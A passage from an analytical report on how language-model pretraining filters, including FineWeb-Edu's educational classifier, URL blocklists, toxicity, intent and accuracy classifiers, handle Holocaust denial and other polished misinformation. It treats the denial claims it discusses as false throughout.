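Meta and Microsoft had already used filters of this kind for Llama 3 and Phi-3, but neither company published its classifier or the filtered text. Hugging Face set out to make a public version from FineWeb, its corpus of 15 trillion tokens from 96 Common Crawl releases.

According to *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), researchers at Hugging Face took 460,000 random pages from one Common Crawl release and had Llama 3 70B, a large model from Meta, rate each from 0 to 5 for educational quality. (Hugging Face's other accounts put the number at 450,000 and 500,000.) The prompt listed five criteria, and Llama 3 added a point for each one the page met. The researchers tried several prompt formats, and this additive one worked best.

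A page gets one point if it has some basic information on an educational topic, even among advertisements. It gets a second if it deals with matters relevant to education, even if superficially or in a muddled way. The third point is for coherent text that suits educational use and introduces ideas from the school curriculum. The fourth is for text like a textbook chapter, clearly written and not too advanced for schoolchildren, and the fifth is for outstanding teaching material with thorough reasoning.

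None of the criteria covers whether the page's statements are true or whether the page gives good evidence for them. The third comes closest, because a rating model that identified a history as false might rate it unfit for educational use, but the prompt includes no instruction to look for errors.

The researchers kept the reading level low so that Llama 3 would not favour highly technical pages such as the abstracts of research papers. They also tried other raters. The smaller of two Mixtral models gave higher scores, and averaging the ratings of three models produced a worse corpus than using Llama 3 alone.

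Rating all of FineWeb with a model as large as Llama 3 70B would have cost far too much, so the researchers trained a small one to copy its ratings. They started from an existing embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. They left that model unchanged and fitted only a simple formula on top of it. With *x* for each number in a page's list, *w* for its weight and *b* for a constant, the score is:

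score = *b* + Σ *w* × *x*

The researchers trained the classifier on 410,000 of Llama 3's ratings. They rounded each page's score to a whole number and kept pages with a result of 3 or more, so an unrounded score of about 2.5 was enough. Scoring the whole corpus took 6,000 hours of processor time. According to *FineWeb-Edu*, Hugging Face's documentation page for the corpus, the filter removed 92 percent of the text and left 1.3 trillion tokens.

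This design makes it hard for the filter to learn that a particular claim is false. The weights can lower the scores of denial texts only if the embedding model gives those texts noticeably different numbers from accurate texts about the same events. The rated pages would also have to include enough denial texts to affect the weights. If one page in 100,000 denied the Holocaust (an invented figure), the 410,000 rated pages would include about four.

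The filter helps with training. The researchers trained two models of the same size on 350 billion tokens each, one on FineWeb and one on FineWeb-Edu. The filtered text raised accuracy from 33 to 37 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and from 46 to 57 percent on ARC, a set of school science questions. Thresholds above 3 raised scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning but greatly lowered them on two tests of common sense. For developers who need more text, the company also released a version with a threshold of 2, which keeps 5.4 trillion tokens, over a third of FineWeb.

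### How closely the small model copies the ratings

Hugging Face's *FineWeb-Edu classifier*, the small model's own documentation, compares its scores with Llama 3's ratings on 46,867 pages that it had not seen in training. The two agreed exactly on 71 percent. From the published counts one can work out pass rates for pages with each rating:

| Llama 3's rating | Pages | Kept at threshold 2 | Kept at threshold 3 |
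|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,694 | 0.8% | 0% |
| 1 | 26,512 | 12.3% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 10,322 | 68.7% | 7.4% |
| 3 | 3,407 | 98.0% | 54.8% |
| 4 | 807 | 99.5% | 87.4% |
| 5 | 125 | 100% | 85.6% |

The classifier almost never passes a page that Llama 3 rated as worthless, but it is much less reliable near the threshold. At a threshold of 3, it drops 38 percent of the pages that Llama 3 rated 3 or higher, and 24 percent of the pages it keeps were rated below 3.

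Hugging Face reports an F1 score of 82 percent for agreement at this threshold. F1 combines the share of selected pages that are correct with the share of correct pages that the model selects. Calculated from the counts, F1 is 68 percent for the pages to keep and 97 percent for the pages to drop, and 82 is close to their average. Much of the high score therefore comes from the easy task of rejecting poor pages.

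The company also warns that the classifier "might overfit to academic looking content" at the higher scores, and partly for that reason recommends a threshold of 3 rather than a higher one. Holocaust deniers have tried to copy the look of academic work since the 1970s. But the company gives no figures for the problem, so it is hard to know how much a numbered heading or a footnote raises a page's score.

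### What the filter keeps

The public preview of FineWeb-Edu includes a page on the "Chinese pregnancy calendar", a chart with no scientific basis that is supposed to predict the sex of an unborn baby. The page scored 3.13. A page by the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that fights antisemitism, explains how extremist literature in prisons encourages ethnic hatred, and it scored lower, at 2.80. The preview also includes a page that opens with a list of blog categories such as "Creative teaching and learning (28 posts)", which scored 2.64. Three pages are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that a page on a suitable subject can pass even if it is false or has hardly any content.

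The filter also changes the mix of subjects. Hugging Face's researchers sorted 50,000 pages from each corpus into topics and found that FineWeb-Edu had a larger share of "History, Culture, Politics" and a smaller share of business, entertainment and travel. Denial literature is mostly about history and politics, so its subject matter probably helps it pass the filter, just as it helps accurate history.

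The researchers used perplexity to measure how well models trained on each corpus predicted text from various sources. A model usually predicts a kind of writing better when its training data contain more of it, so comparing the perplexities shows which styles of writing the filter favours.

| Source of test text | Perplexity after FineWeb | Perplexity after FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| Academic papers (peS2o collection) | 12.2 | 10.2 |
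| Wikipedia, history by period | 12.9 | 11.0 |
| General web pages (Common Crawl in Dolma) | 14.5 | 18.3 |
| Reddit (Dolma) | 23.8 | 29.9 |
| Incels, a misogynist forum | 18.3 | 20.8 |

The model trained on FineWeb-Edu predicted academic and encyclopedic text better than the model trained on FineWeb, but it was worse at predicting forum posts. It was also generally worse at predicting text from 4chan and Gab, two sites known for extremist posts. The educational filter therefore seems to remove a good deal of crude abuse, although nobody designed it to. It would probably also remove Holocaust denial written as forum insults, but not necessarily denial written as an article, which would have the style that the filter scores highly.

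When Hugging Face made FineWeb, it chose not to score pages by their similarity to Wikipedia, because such methods remove too much writing in some dialects. It also chose not to use a toxicity classifier, because these too often flag text about particular social groups. To limit toxic content, it filtered pages by web address, but it warns that a significant number of toxic documents remain.

### The first 512 tokens

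Like the classifier used for the Gaperon models, this one takes in at most 512 tokens, as Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz note. Hugging Face's sample code cuts off any text beyond that limit. A 6,000-word journal article has roughly 8,000 tokens, so its score depends on about 6 percent of the text.

In an article with footnotes, those tokens might cover the title, the author's name and position, and the opening paragraphs. The classifier would miss most of the argument, nearly all of the quoted documents, and any notes and bibliography at the end. Archive references in endnotes, which could worsen a page's score on a perplexity filter, would not affect its score from this classifier.

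Because the classifier reads only the opening of a long text, it can miss problems that are visible later on. An article might begin with a neutral account of wartime deportations and deny the gas chambers ten pages later, against all the evidence, but the classifier would score only the neutral part. If a historian opened by quoting a denier at length, the score would be based largely on the denier's words. Even with a longer window, the classifier could not check sources, so it would not expose a misreading like Irving's of Himmler's telephone log.

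Hugging Face's newer corpus, *FinePDFs-Edu*, applies almost the same prompt to PDF files, the format in which many scanned books and journals circulate. It also uses more of each document's text, scoring the first 2,048 tokens and, if the document is longer than 10,000 characters, the last 2,048 as well. The document receives the higher of the two scores. Scholarly articles often end with notes, but a page of archive references can't pull the document's score below that of its opening.

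Only about 2 percent of PDFs scored 3 or more, so the company had to relax the threshold and kept the top 10 percent. By its own figures, a threshold of 2 would have kept only 5.5 percent, which means some of the documents it kept must have scored below 2. The looser cutoff may admit more specialised work, including work that is wrong.

### Nemotron-CC and a test of style

The chip maker NVIDIA built its own educational classifiers for Nemotron-CC, a large corpus made from Common Crawl. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) reports that the company released them in its NeMo Curator software. Two of them, NemoCurator Mixtral and NemoCurator Nemotron, are named after the large models whose ratings they copy. Both use the same embedding model and 512-token window as Hugging Face's classifier.

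In May 2026, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested all three classifiers for the fault of scoring a page differently when only its style has changed. They had a language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia articles while keeping their information, then scored both versions of each page.

| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, restyled | Pages that newly passed at threshold 3 |
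|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The percentages in the table come from the body of the paper, where NemoCurator Mixtral has the highest figure. The abstract instead gives about 7 percent for FineWeb-Edu. The paper does not explain the difference, which is too small to affect the argument.

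Six percent is large compared with the share of pages that pass in the first place, which was about 7.5 percent in Hugging Face's own test sample. If another 6 percent pass after restyling, the number of accepted pages rises by up to four fifths, even though restyling adds no information.

One of the pages was a personal review of a cup of tea with chocolate chips in it. After restyling, its score on the FineWeb-Edu classifier rose from 0.52 to 2.76, which rounds to 3 and passes. A page inviting readers to reply with haiku rose from −0.04 to 1.79, which rounds to 2 and meets the looser threshold. A lesson on binary code fell slightly, from 4.17 to 4.15. In a further test with 20,000 pages from each of 26 subject areas, the restyled versions scored higher on average in every area.

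A rewritten page may deserve its higher score, because the criteria reward clear and coherent writing and the new version may be easier to learn from. But neither version of the tea review seems useful for teaching in a school. The researchers acknowledge that their numbers are approximate, since automatic rewriting can accidentally change a page's content. They also did not separate true pages from false ones, so the experiment measures how much style affects the classifiers' scores, not how often the classifiers accept falsehoods.

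Part of the problem is the ratings the classifiers learned from. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked master's students to rate 100 pages by the same criteria, with three students rating each page. Their scores averaged 0.77 points below those of Llama 3.1 70B, a close relative of the model Hugging Face had used. With a gap that large, many pages the model rates 3 would fall below the threshold. The usual gap is probably smaller, because the researchers had picked pages whose classifier scores changed most with restyling.

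Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, found that a reference classifier trained only on Nordic languages ranked French pages in nearly the same order as one trained on French (a correlation of 0.88). A language model trained on the French pages the Nordic classifier chose did slightly better on average. The researchers similarly could not tell whether the classifiers had learned something about meaning or only formatting habits that good examples share across languages.

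They also tried to make their classifiers less dependent on fluent writing. For bad examples, they replaced random web pages with pages that a first classifier had ranked between the 50th and 75th percentiles. These pages tended to be fluent but not very useful. The change improved results in French and Spanish. But they chose the pages by score and didn't check the claims in them, so the method would teach a classifier to reject falsehoods only if those pages happened to contain many of them.

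### Vaccines and autism in the looser version

Searches of the filtered text give more direct evidence that false claims pass the filter. In *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (August 2025) described a search engine for training data and tried it on the version of FineWeb-Edu with a threshold of 2. They searched three of its 95 crawls, chosen at random, for phrases from a list of common misinformation, including "vaccines cause autism", which medical research has refuted.

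They printed extracts from nine of the top results. Judging by these extracts, two pages assert the claim, five reject it, and two report on court cases that parents brought. One of the pages that reject it, from a parenting site, states that there is clear evidence against a link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Another reports that a special American court found no evidence for the claim in three test cases.

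The page that best matched the exact phrase claims that vaccines caused autism in Japanese children and promises supporting data from "formal peer refereed medical papers". The claim is false. The page uses the authority of medical research to support it, much as Leuchter used that of a chemistry laboratory. The words "peer refereed" make the page seem trustworthy, and the classifier cannot look up the papers.

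One of the two court reports came from Infowars, an American website known for conspiracy theories. The page was a news agency's story, which mentioned that the scientific community disagreed with the parents. The filter on web addresses had let through a notorious site, though this article was fairly ordinary.

The search can't show how common such pages are. The engine ranks results by how well their words match the query, so the top nine are weak evidence of the proportions among all the pages on the subject. Some or all of the pages Altemir Marinas and colleagues found may also be missing from FineWeb-Edu at the stricter threshold of 3, which has only about a quarter as much text as the version they searched. They did not report the individual pages' scores.

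Developers do train models on the looser version. Apertus, an open Swiss language model, was trained on English pages with a score of 2 or higher, according to *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues, 2025). Those pages make up 4.8 trillion of the 8.6 trillion tokens in the researchers' later, larger index of the Apertus training data. The Apertus developers also ran toxicity classifiers in nine languages, but a calm page about vaccines and medical papers is unlikely to contain insults or threats.

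Developers also still train new models on FineWeb-Edu. *EngGPT2* (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) describes an Italian model that drew 52, 48 and 21 percent of its text from the dataset in three successive stages of pretraining, which comes to about 1.1 trillion of 2.5 trillion tokens. The developers added a filter for copyrighted material but otherwise relied on the cleaning and quality scores of the datasets' original makers. A false page that passed Hugging Face's classifier in 2024 could therefore enter the training data of a model released in 2026 without going through another quality filter.

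### Applying the criteria to a denial article

Nobody has published educational scores for denial texts, so the table gives predictions based on the criteria. They cover a calm denial essay on the Second World War, of the sort that appeared in the *Journal of Historical Review*, and Leuchter's discredited report on the gas chambers.

| What earns the point | Calm essay | Leuchter's report |
|---|---|---|
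| Some information on an educational topic | Likely | Likely |
| Matter relevant to education, even if superficial | Likely | Likely |
| Coherent, fit for educational use, school concepts | Uncertain | Doubtful |
| Like a textbook chapter, at school level | Unlikely | Very unlikely |
| Outstanding teaching material | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |

By this reasoning, the essay would get a 2 or a 3, which fall on either side of the usual threshold. Its subject is taught in schools and its writing is coherent, but it is written for people who already know the period, so it is too specialised to resemble a textbook. Leuchter's report would more likely get a 2, because its tables of concentrations are much too advanced for schoolchildren. The Kraków study and Green's statement would lose points for the same reason.

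If such texts passed as often as other pages with the same ratings, the earlier figures suggest that roughly 7 percent of those rated 2 and 55 percent of those rated 3 would pass at a threshold of 3. At the looser threshold, roughly 69 and 98 percent would pass. The true rates could be higher if the classifier favours academic-looking pages, as Hugging Face suspects.

The filter scores the essay with a small model, which processes only the opening few hundred words and uses weights fitted to Llama 3's ratings of other pages. Most of the rated pages about the war were presumably ordinary history, so an essay that opens like them should get a similar score. The main reason to expect a lower score is that Llama 3 almost certainly learned in training that the Holocaust happened and might rate the essay 0 as denial, but the filter doesn't run Llama 3 on the essay.

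The criterion on reading level may keep out more denial texts than the criteria on content. Museums and schools publish many pages that explain the Holocaust to children, and those pages fit the criteria much better than a long article about the wording of a wartime document. A simply written pamphlet such as *Did Six Million Really Die?* would be at less of a disadvantage. The pamphlet falsely answers no, but the criteria don't deduct points for false claims.

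## Filters that look at content or source

Perplexity, reference and educational filters select pages mainly by form and subject. Developers could instead try to catch a polite, well-written denial text by its source, tone, intent or accuracy. The blocklist of web addresses used to build several large corpora has no category for Holocaust denial. A recent classifier that sorts pages by intent caught only 57 percent of those spreading misinformation and similar material, and most of the pages it flagged wrongly were reporting on harm.

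### Address blocklists

A blocklist filter checks only the site's name, so a scholarly style doesn't affect whether it removes a text. If the list included the website of the Institute for Historical Review, for example, the filter would remove all the back issues of the institute's journal hosted there.

Many developers use the same list, UT1, which Fabrice Prigent maintains at a university in Toulouse. According to *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022), schools usually use it to control internet access, people and automated searches add sites to it, and Prigent updates it two or three times a week. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) gives UT1 as an example of the lists used for FineWeb and the training data of Meta's Llama 3.

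Université Toulouse Capitole's *UT1 Blacklists* (2017), a public copy of the list, had 65 categories in late 2024. None was for Holocaust denial. Prigent could file a denial site under one of the last three categories in this table:

| Category | Entries |
|---|---|
| Adult sites | 4,642,992 |
| Fake news | 1,085 |
| Aggressive sites | 394 |
| Sects | 145 |

A developer would also have to use the right category. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a corpus whose developers chose ten categories from UT1, including aggressive sites, described as "hate, racism, etc", but not fake news. The aggressive category had 390 entries at the time and had gained four more by late 2024, while the adult category had gained more than 126,000.

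*FLUX* (2026) describes a pipeline that still uses this method, rejecting a page if its domain exactly matches an entry in UT1. On a sample from a 2025 crawl, this removed 0.26 percent of the tokens. Three further steps checked the page's address for bad words and removed another 0.08 percent. The address of a denial institute is unlikely to contain such words.

Exact matching also misses copies on general hosts. If someone uploads a denial book to a document-sharing platform, the program checks only the platform's name, so the list must either block the whole platform or let the book through. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) found that the 25 largest sources in C4, a corpus made from a 2019 crawl, included the publishing platform Scribd and ipfs.io, which gives access to a distributed file system.

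The RefinedWeb developers tested the blocklist on 832 million pages, and 6.04 million matched. They inspected every address with more than 4,000 matches and removed a few harmless but very large sites, including blogging platforms, from the list. This was sensible, but the list would no longer block a denial blog on one of those platforms.

Developers can extend a blocklist automatically by adding sites where the share of pages with forbidden expressions exceeds a threshold. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a list extended this way with a small threshold, and reports that it blocks many harmless websites. A similar rule for phrases common in denial literature would probably also block museums and other sites that document it.

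### Toxicity classifiers

Most toxicity classifiers learn from abusive comments. *WanJuan-CC* (2024) trained its classifier on comments labeled for toxicity, severe toxicity, obscenity, threats, insults and identity hate. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) reports that Google's Perspective learned from forum comments that people had rated for profanity, insults, threats and negativity about identity groups.

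None of these labels is for falsehood. The identity hate label comes closest to covering Holocaust denial, because many deniers falsely accuse Jews of inventing the genocide. A classifier might learn to flag that accusation if its training comments included enough examples, but a calmly worded version in a long article would look very different from those comments. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's comparison of seven filters, the toxicity classifiers flagged few sentences of any kind.

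*Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) tested Perspective on web pages that two experts had labelled. Perspective flagged 51 percent of the harmful pages, and 80 percent of the pages it flagged were harmful. Because Perspective works best on short text, the researchers cut each page into 500-character pieces and used the highest score.

Taking the highest score makes sense when one part of a page contains the abuse, but it puts long documents at a disadvantage. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags one harmless piece in 1,000. A short article of four pieces then has a 0.4 percent chance of a false alarm. Gray's judgment in the Irving case has 335 pages, which at 2,000 characters a page would make 1,340 pieces. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be:

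1 − 0.999^1340 ≈ 0.74

The real risk could be higher because the judgment quotes antisemitic remarks. A denial article of ordinary length without slurs would be much less likely to trigger the filter.

Toxicity scores and quality scores also measure different things. Longpre and colleagues found that documents with high toxicity scores had better quality scores, on average, than documents with low toxicity scores. They suggest this may be due to books, which combine well-edited sentences with strong language and sexual content.

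### Classifiers that judge intent

Mendu and colleagues at Microsoft tried to separate pages that promote harm from pages that discuss it. For each of five kinds of harm, they label a page Safe if it is unrelated to the harm, Topical if it discusses the harm neutrally, and Toxic if it promotes the harm. One kind is "ideological harm", where Toxic covers health disinformation, political radicalisation and pseudoscience, and Topical covers work such as academic analysis of conspiracy theories.

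Holocaust denial that imitates research would probably count as Toxic ideological harm, although some of it might also count as hate. A museum's page about the same claims should be Topical. The two may share most of their vocabulary, so a classifier that reliably told them apart would do something the quality filters cannot.

To test this, the researchers took a million random pages from Common Crawl and used a broad prompt to pick about 50,000 that might involve harm. From these they drew 491 pages for the experts to label, including some unrelated ones. They then wrote detailed instructions for GPT-4 Omni, an OpenAI model, and compared its labels with the experts' labels.

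The model found 57 percent of Toxic ideological pages, and 80 percent of its flags for that category were correct. The test included only 50 such pages, so the true detection rate could plausibly be between about 43 and 71 percent. The paper does not give a separate rate for Holocaust denial, which could be easier or harder to detect than, say, false health advice.

The researchers had tuned the wording of the instructions for GPT-4 Omni, and the instructions also worked poorly with other models. Across all five harms, GPT-4 Omni found 79 percent of the Toxic pages, Gemini 2 Flash 55 percent, Gemma 2 27B 23 percent and a version of DeepSeek's R1 3 percent.

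HarmFormer is a small model trained on 253,000 pages labelled by GPT-4 Omni, because running a large model on billions of pages would be expensive. For ideological harm, it found 57 percent of the pages that GPT-4 Omni had labelled Toxic, and 64 percent of the pages it flagged had that label. Its detection rate against the experts' labels would probably be lower, because GPT-4 Omni had missed many harmful pages. Most of HarmFormer's false alarms across the five harms were pages that reported hateful statements or other harm without endorsing it.

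The researchers also used GPT-4 Omni to label a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. These are the shares for ideological harm:

| Collection | Toxic | Topical |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| C4 | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| FineWeb | 0.6% | 2.1% |

Both kinds of page were roughly three times as common in FineWeb as in the raw crawl. About a fifth to a quarter of the pages on these subjects were Toxic in all three collections. Mendu and colleagues explain that C4 and FineWeb have more news and fewer shopping pages. The filters apparently raised the share of articles on contested subjects but did little to separate harmful articles from neutral ones.

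This evidence is limited because the labels contain many errors, the category is much broader than Holocaust denial, and the three samples did not come from the same set of pages. The comparison also does not test reference or educational classifiers, since C4 and FineWeb rely on simple rules and blocklists.

### Scores for factual accuracy

*Edu-QuRating* (Garrod, Ince and colleagues, September 2026) presented a set of classifiers, including one for factual accuracy. The accuracy classifier's criteria are correctness, precision, internal consistency and the absence of unsupported claims, whereas the rating criteria for the FineWeb-Edu classifier did not mention accuracy.

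The researchers, who work at Fab AI, showed GPT-4.1-mini two excerpts of up to 512 tokens at a time and asked which met the criteria better. They used 200,000 comparisons to train a smaller model that gives each text a score of its own. For two texts with scores *s*₁ and *s*₂, the model estimates:

chance that GPT-4.1-mini prefers the second text = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(*s*₂ − *s*₁)))

If the second text scores two points higher, the chance is about 88 percent.

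On new pairs, the small model predicted GPT-4.1-mini's choice 91.7 percent of the time, averaged over six criteria, including factual accuracy. That figure measures agreement with GPT-4.1-mini, which can be wrong about the facts.

This method still looks more promising than the others for catching flat denial. GPT-4.1-mini, like Llama 3, would probably identify it as false, and the criteria here include accuracy. The small model may have learned to do the same, but only if the comparisons or its own earlier training provided enough information.

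But neither model can look up sources, so GPT-4.1-mini could treat a precise date and an archive reference as support for a claim. Omissions are even harder to detect, because the missing evidence is not in the text.

Unlike the educational classifiers that stop after 512 tokens, Edu-QuRating scores every 512-token piece of a document and averages the results. A false claim late in an article therefore affects the score, but many harmless pieces can offset it. Suppose a long article has 16 pieces. Fourteen give accurate background and score 1, and two deny, against all the evidence, that the gas chambers existed and score −3. The article's average is 0.5, which may still be above the threshold.

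One result suggests that the score does respond to content to some extent. When Garrod and colleagues scored about 15,800 educational materials, the accuracy scores for preschool texts fell into two clusters, one of which they suspect consists of fairy tales and other fantasy. But fairy tales also have a distinctive style, so the score could have responded to that instead.

They then filtered FineWeb-Edu-Fortified, a version of FineWeb-Edu with more duplicates removed. They kept documents that scored above the median for accuracy, engagement and teaching structure, which left 16.12 percent. This filter might remove a denial article because it is dull, but it might also remove Evans's report for the same reason.

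One run accidentally used lower thresholds than intended for accuracy and engagement and a higher one for structure. A model trained on the resulting text averaged 39.6 percent on nine tests, compared with 39.0 percent for the intended filter and 38.1 percent for plain FineWeb-Edu. With only one run of each kind, the differences may be due to chance. But if more runs showed the same differences, developers who choose filters by test scores would have little reason to be strict about accuracy.

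### Telling science from its imitation

*Four Shades of Life Sciences* (Seidlmayer, Galke and Förstner, 2025) presents a dataset that seems suitable for testing whether a classifier can recognise pseudo-scholarly text. It contains 2,603 texts on 14 topics from 17 sources, divided into four classes. The scientific texts came from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers. The "alternative scientific" texts came largely from journals on homeopathy and similar practices, which have the form of research but often lack its standards of evidence. The other two classes were popular health writing and articles from known disinformation websites.

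The best classifier, a language model trained on biomedical text, reached an F1 score of 0.986, where 1 is perfect. A much simpler program that weighed individual words reached 0.97.

These results depended on particular words. The classifiers associated "homeopathic" and "herbal" with alternative science, and also "Delhi", because many of the homeopathy studies came from India. They associated contractions and the word "your" with disinformation. They associated "et al" and "patients" with real science, but associated "journal" and "university" more closely with alternative science.

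So the classifiers separated the homeopathy journals from medical research partly by subject, and picked out the disinformation sites partly by their chatty style, which the *Journal of Historical Review* mostly avoided. Each text's label came from its source, and nobody tested true and false articles written in the same style. The classifier still worked well overall on topics it had not seen in training, but those texts came from the same sources as the training texts.

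Seidlmayer and colleagues call style a proxy and say that their method should not be the only basis for judging a text. They chose it partly because checking statements one by one can miss disinformation that works by leaving facts out. Irving's use of Wisliceny is a good example of such an omission, but analyzing style would not have revealed it either.

### What filters remove by mistake

Museums, courts and historians have to quote denial to refute it. A filter triggered by the quoted words may remove their pages and keep a denial article that contains no slurs.

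Dodge and colleagues documented this kind of error in C4, whose developers had discarded every page containing a word from a list of "bad" words. The list was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. The researchers sorted 100,000 of the discarded pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31 percent of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, law and politics.

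The list also discarded 42 percent of pages in African American English and 32 percent in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 percent in white-aligned English. Dodge and colleagues recommended against using such lists and pointed out that people can express hatred without any of the listed words.

Their figures also show that the list removed long documents disproportionately. It removed about 30 million of 395 million pages, or 8 percent, but 21 percent of the text. The discarded pages averaged about 1,400 tokens, and the remaining pages averaged 430. Longer documents have more chances to contain a listed word, so court judgments and detailed refutations are more likely to be removed.

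The RefinedWeb developers cited this problem when they decided to filter adult material by web address alone. They also worried that classifiers would remove too much writing by minorities.

### One page in 100,000

Even an accurate detector is wrong about most of the pages it flags when its target is rare. In a hypothetical example, one page in 100,000 is Holocaust denial, and a detector finds 95 percent of denial pages and wrongly flags 1 percent of all others. This detector is considerably better than the one Mendu and colleagues tested on ideological harm.

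Among 10 million pages, 100 are denial and the detector finds 95 of them. It also flags 1 percent of the other 9,999,900 pages, which is 99,999. The share of flags that are correct is:

95 ÷ (95 + 99,999) ≈ 0.00095

That is about one in a thousand. For half of its flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one page in 105,000.

A developer might accept this, because the false alarms would remove 1 percent of the pages, far less than simple rules and the removal of duplicates already discard. Losing 1 percent at random would hardly matter, but these errors would probably be concentrated in other pages about the Holocaust, which are the pages most like Holocaust denial.

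Checking only pages that mention the Holocaust would reduce the false alarms. If one page in 1,000 mentions it, and these include all the denial pages, the detector has 10,000 pages to check. With the same error rates, it finds 95 denial pages and wrongly flags 99 others, so nearly half its flags are correct.

However, a detector is likely to make more mistakes on pages about the Holocaust than on recipes or football reports. If it wrongly flags 20 percent of the accurate pages, it removes 1,980 of them along with the 95 denial pages, so only about one flag in 22 is correct. A developer should therefore test a detector on museum pages, court judgments and refutations, because its error rate on ordinary web pages is a poor guide to how often it will remove accurate pages like these.

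### Whether to remove denial texts at all

The main argument for removal is that models tend to reproduce what they learn from. Longpre and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on C4 after removing documents with high Perspective scores. The more they removed, the less toxic text the models produced. The quality filter instead increased toxic output, so a developer cannot rely on it to reduce toxicity.

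Mendu and colleagues had six models continue the openings of web pages. About 14 percent of the continuations spread ideological harm when the opening was harmless or neutral, and 61 percent did when the opening was already ideologically harmful. The researchers had not yet trained a model on filtered text to see whether these rates would fall.

The case for keeping such text is that a model may need to know it. In the experiments by Longpre and colleagues, models trained on heavily filtered text were worse at recognising toxic language. The best at this were models trained after the researchers had removed the *least* toxic documents. Filtering also tended to lower results on question-answering tests:

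| Documents removed | Text kept | Average change in results |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2 |
| Above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7 |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2 |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0 |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7 |

Part of the decline may come from training on less text. Because Perspective is designed to detect insults and threats, the findings apply to polite denial only by analogy. Still, it seems plausible that a model trained without denial literature would be worse at recognising and answering its arguments. It could learn some of these arguments from refutations, unless the filter had removed the refutations too.

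Another option is to keep denial texts but label them or place a refutation alongside them. Seidlmayer and colleagues favour something like this for human readers, with quality indicators added to texts. They worry that broad suppression could affect borderline cases and new ideas. That concern applies more to medicine, where evidence on many questions is still changing, than to whether the Holocaust happened.

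Labelling training text would also require a detector, so the base-rate problem would remain. Wrongly labelling a page does less damage than wrongly deleting it, because the page stays in the corpus. But if most of the labelled pages came from museums and historians, the model could learn to treat those sources as unreliable. It would be safest to label pages from sites that people have already identified as publishing denial, which again depends on someone keeping a list.

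In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) question whether developers need filters at all. They trained models on a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. Filtering helped small models. But models with at least 330 million parameters, given enough passes through the data, predicted test text better when trained on the unfiltered sample than on any filtered version. Large models also tolerated added pages of random letters and benefited from added pages of shuffled words.

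They estimate that, on the full Common Crawl collection they used, training without a filter would start to outperform training with one at about 10³⁰ calculations. That is roughly 2,000 times as many as in the largest training run they cite, so they expect filters to remain useful while computing power is limited.

They also name an exception that closely fits Holocaust denial, which is false content that looks identical to high-quality text. They expect a model that reads often enough that Copenhagen is the capital of France to get the capital wrong. Shuffled words differ because a large model can learn to treat them as a separate kind of text.

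Mohri and colleagues argue that such harmful content is fairly rare in Common Crawl. To check, they searched for pages related to exam questions in four subjects and had GPT-5-mini judge whether each page supported or contradicted the correct answer. In astronomy, an average of 2.03 pages per question supported the correct answer and 0.14 contradicted it. The figures were 2.80 and 0.23 in medical genetics, and 5.89 and zero in world religions.

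They call this a very brief study, and its subjects are poor proxies for Holocaust denial. Few people have a motive to publish wrong answers to genetics questions, but deniers have spent decades producing false accounts of Auschwitz. Accurate pages about the Holocaust probably still far outnumber denial pages, but the ratio of accurate to false pages could be quite different from the ratio for astronomy. The main results would not reveal this difference either, because they measure how well a model predicts text on average, and a model could score well while repeating a false claim about one event.

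## From web page to chatbot answer: what audits have traced

Journalists and researchers have found white supremacist forums and Russian state propaganda in web data used to train language models. In one test, a large Meta model completed an article from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, almost word for word, which is strong evidence that its training data included a copy. Chatbots have also repeated Holocaust denial, including Leuchter's discredited argument about cyanide, but the answers alone do not show where the claims came from.

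### Extremist sites in C4

The Washington Post (2023) ranked the websites in Google's C4 corpus by the number of tokens each supplied. The Allen Institute for AI had re-created the corpus and provided a list of 15.7 million domains. RT came 65th, the far-right news site Breitbart 159th, and Stormfront, a white supremacist site, 27,505th.

A site at that last rank can still supply a lot of text. In *Inside the secret list of websites that make AI chatbots sound smart*, the software developer Willison (2023) reports that the Post's search tool ranked his own blog at number 106,649, with 189,767 tokens. Stormfront ranked far higher, so it must have supplied more than that, at least the length of a long novel. It was still a tiny part of the corpus, since even the largest source, Google's patent archive, made up only 0.46 percent of the tokens, according to Gizmodo.

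The Post also found more than 72,000 instances of the word "swastika", which was on C4's list of banned words. The article does not explain how they got through.

The article names no site devoted to Holocaust denial. Readers could look up particular domains themselves, but the amount of text from a site is a poor measure of how much denial a corpus contains. Stormfront's users write about many subjects, and Scribd, the third largest source in C4, is a site where people upload documents of every kind.

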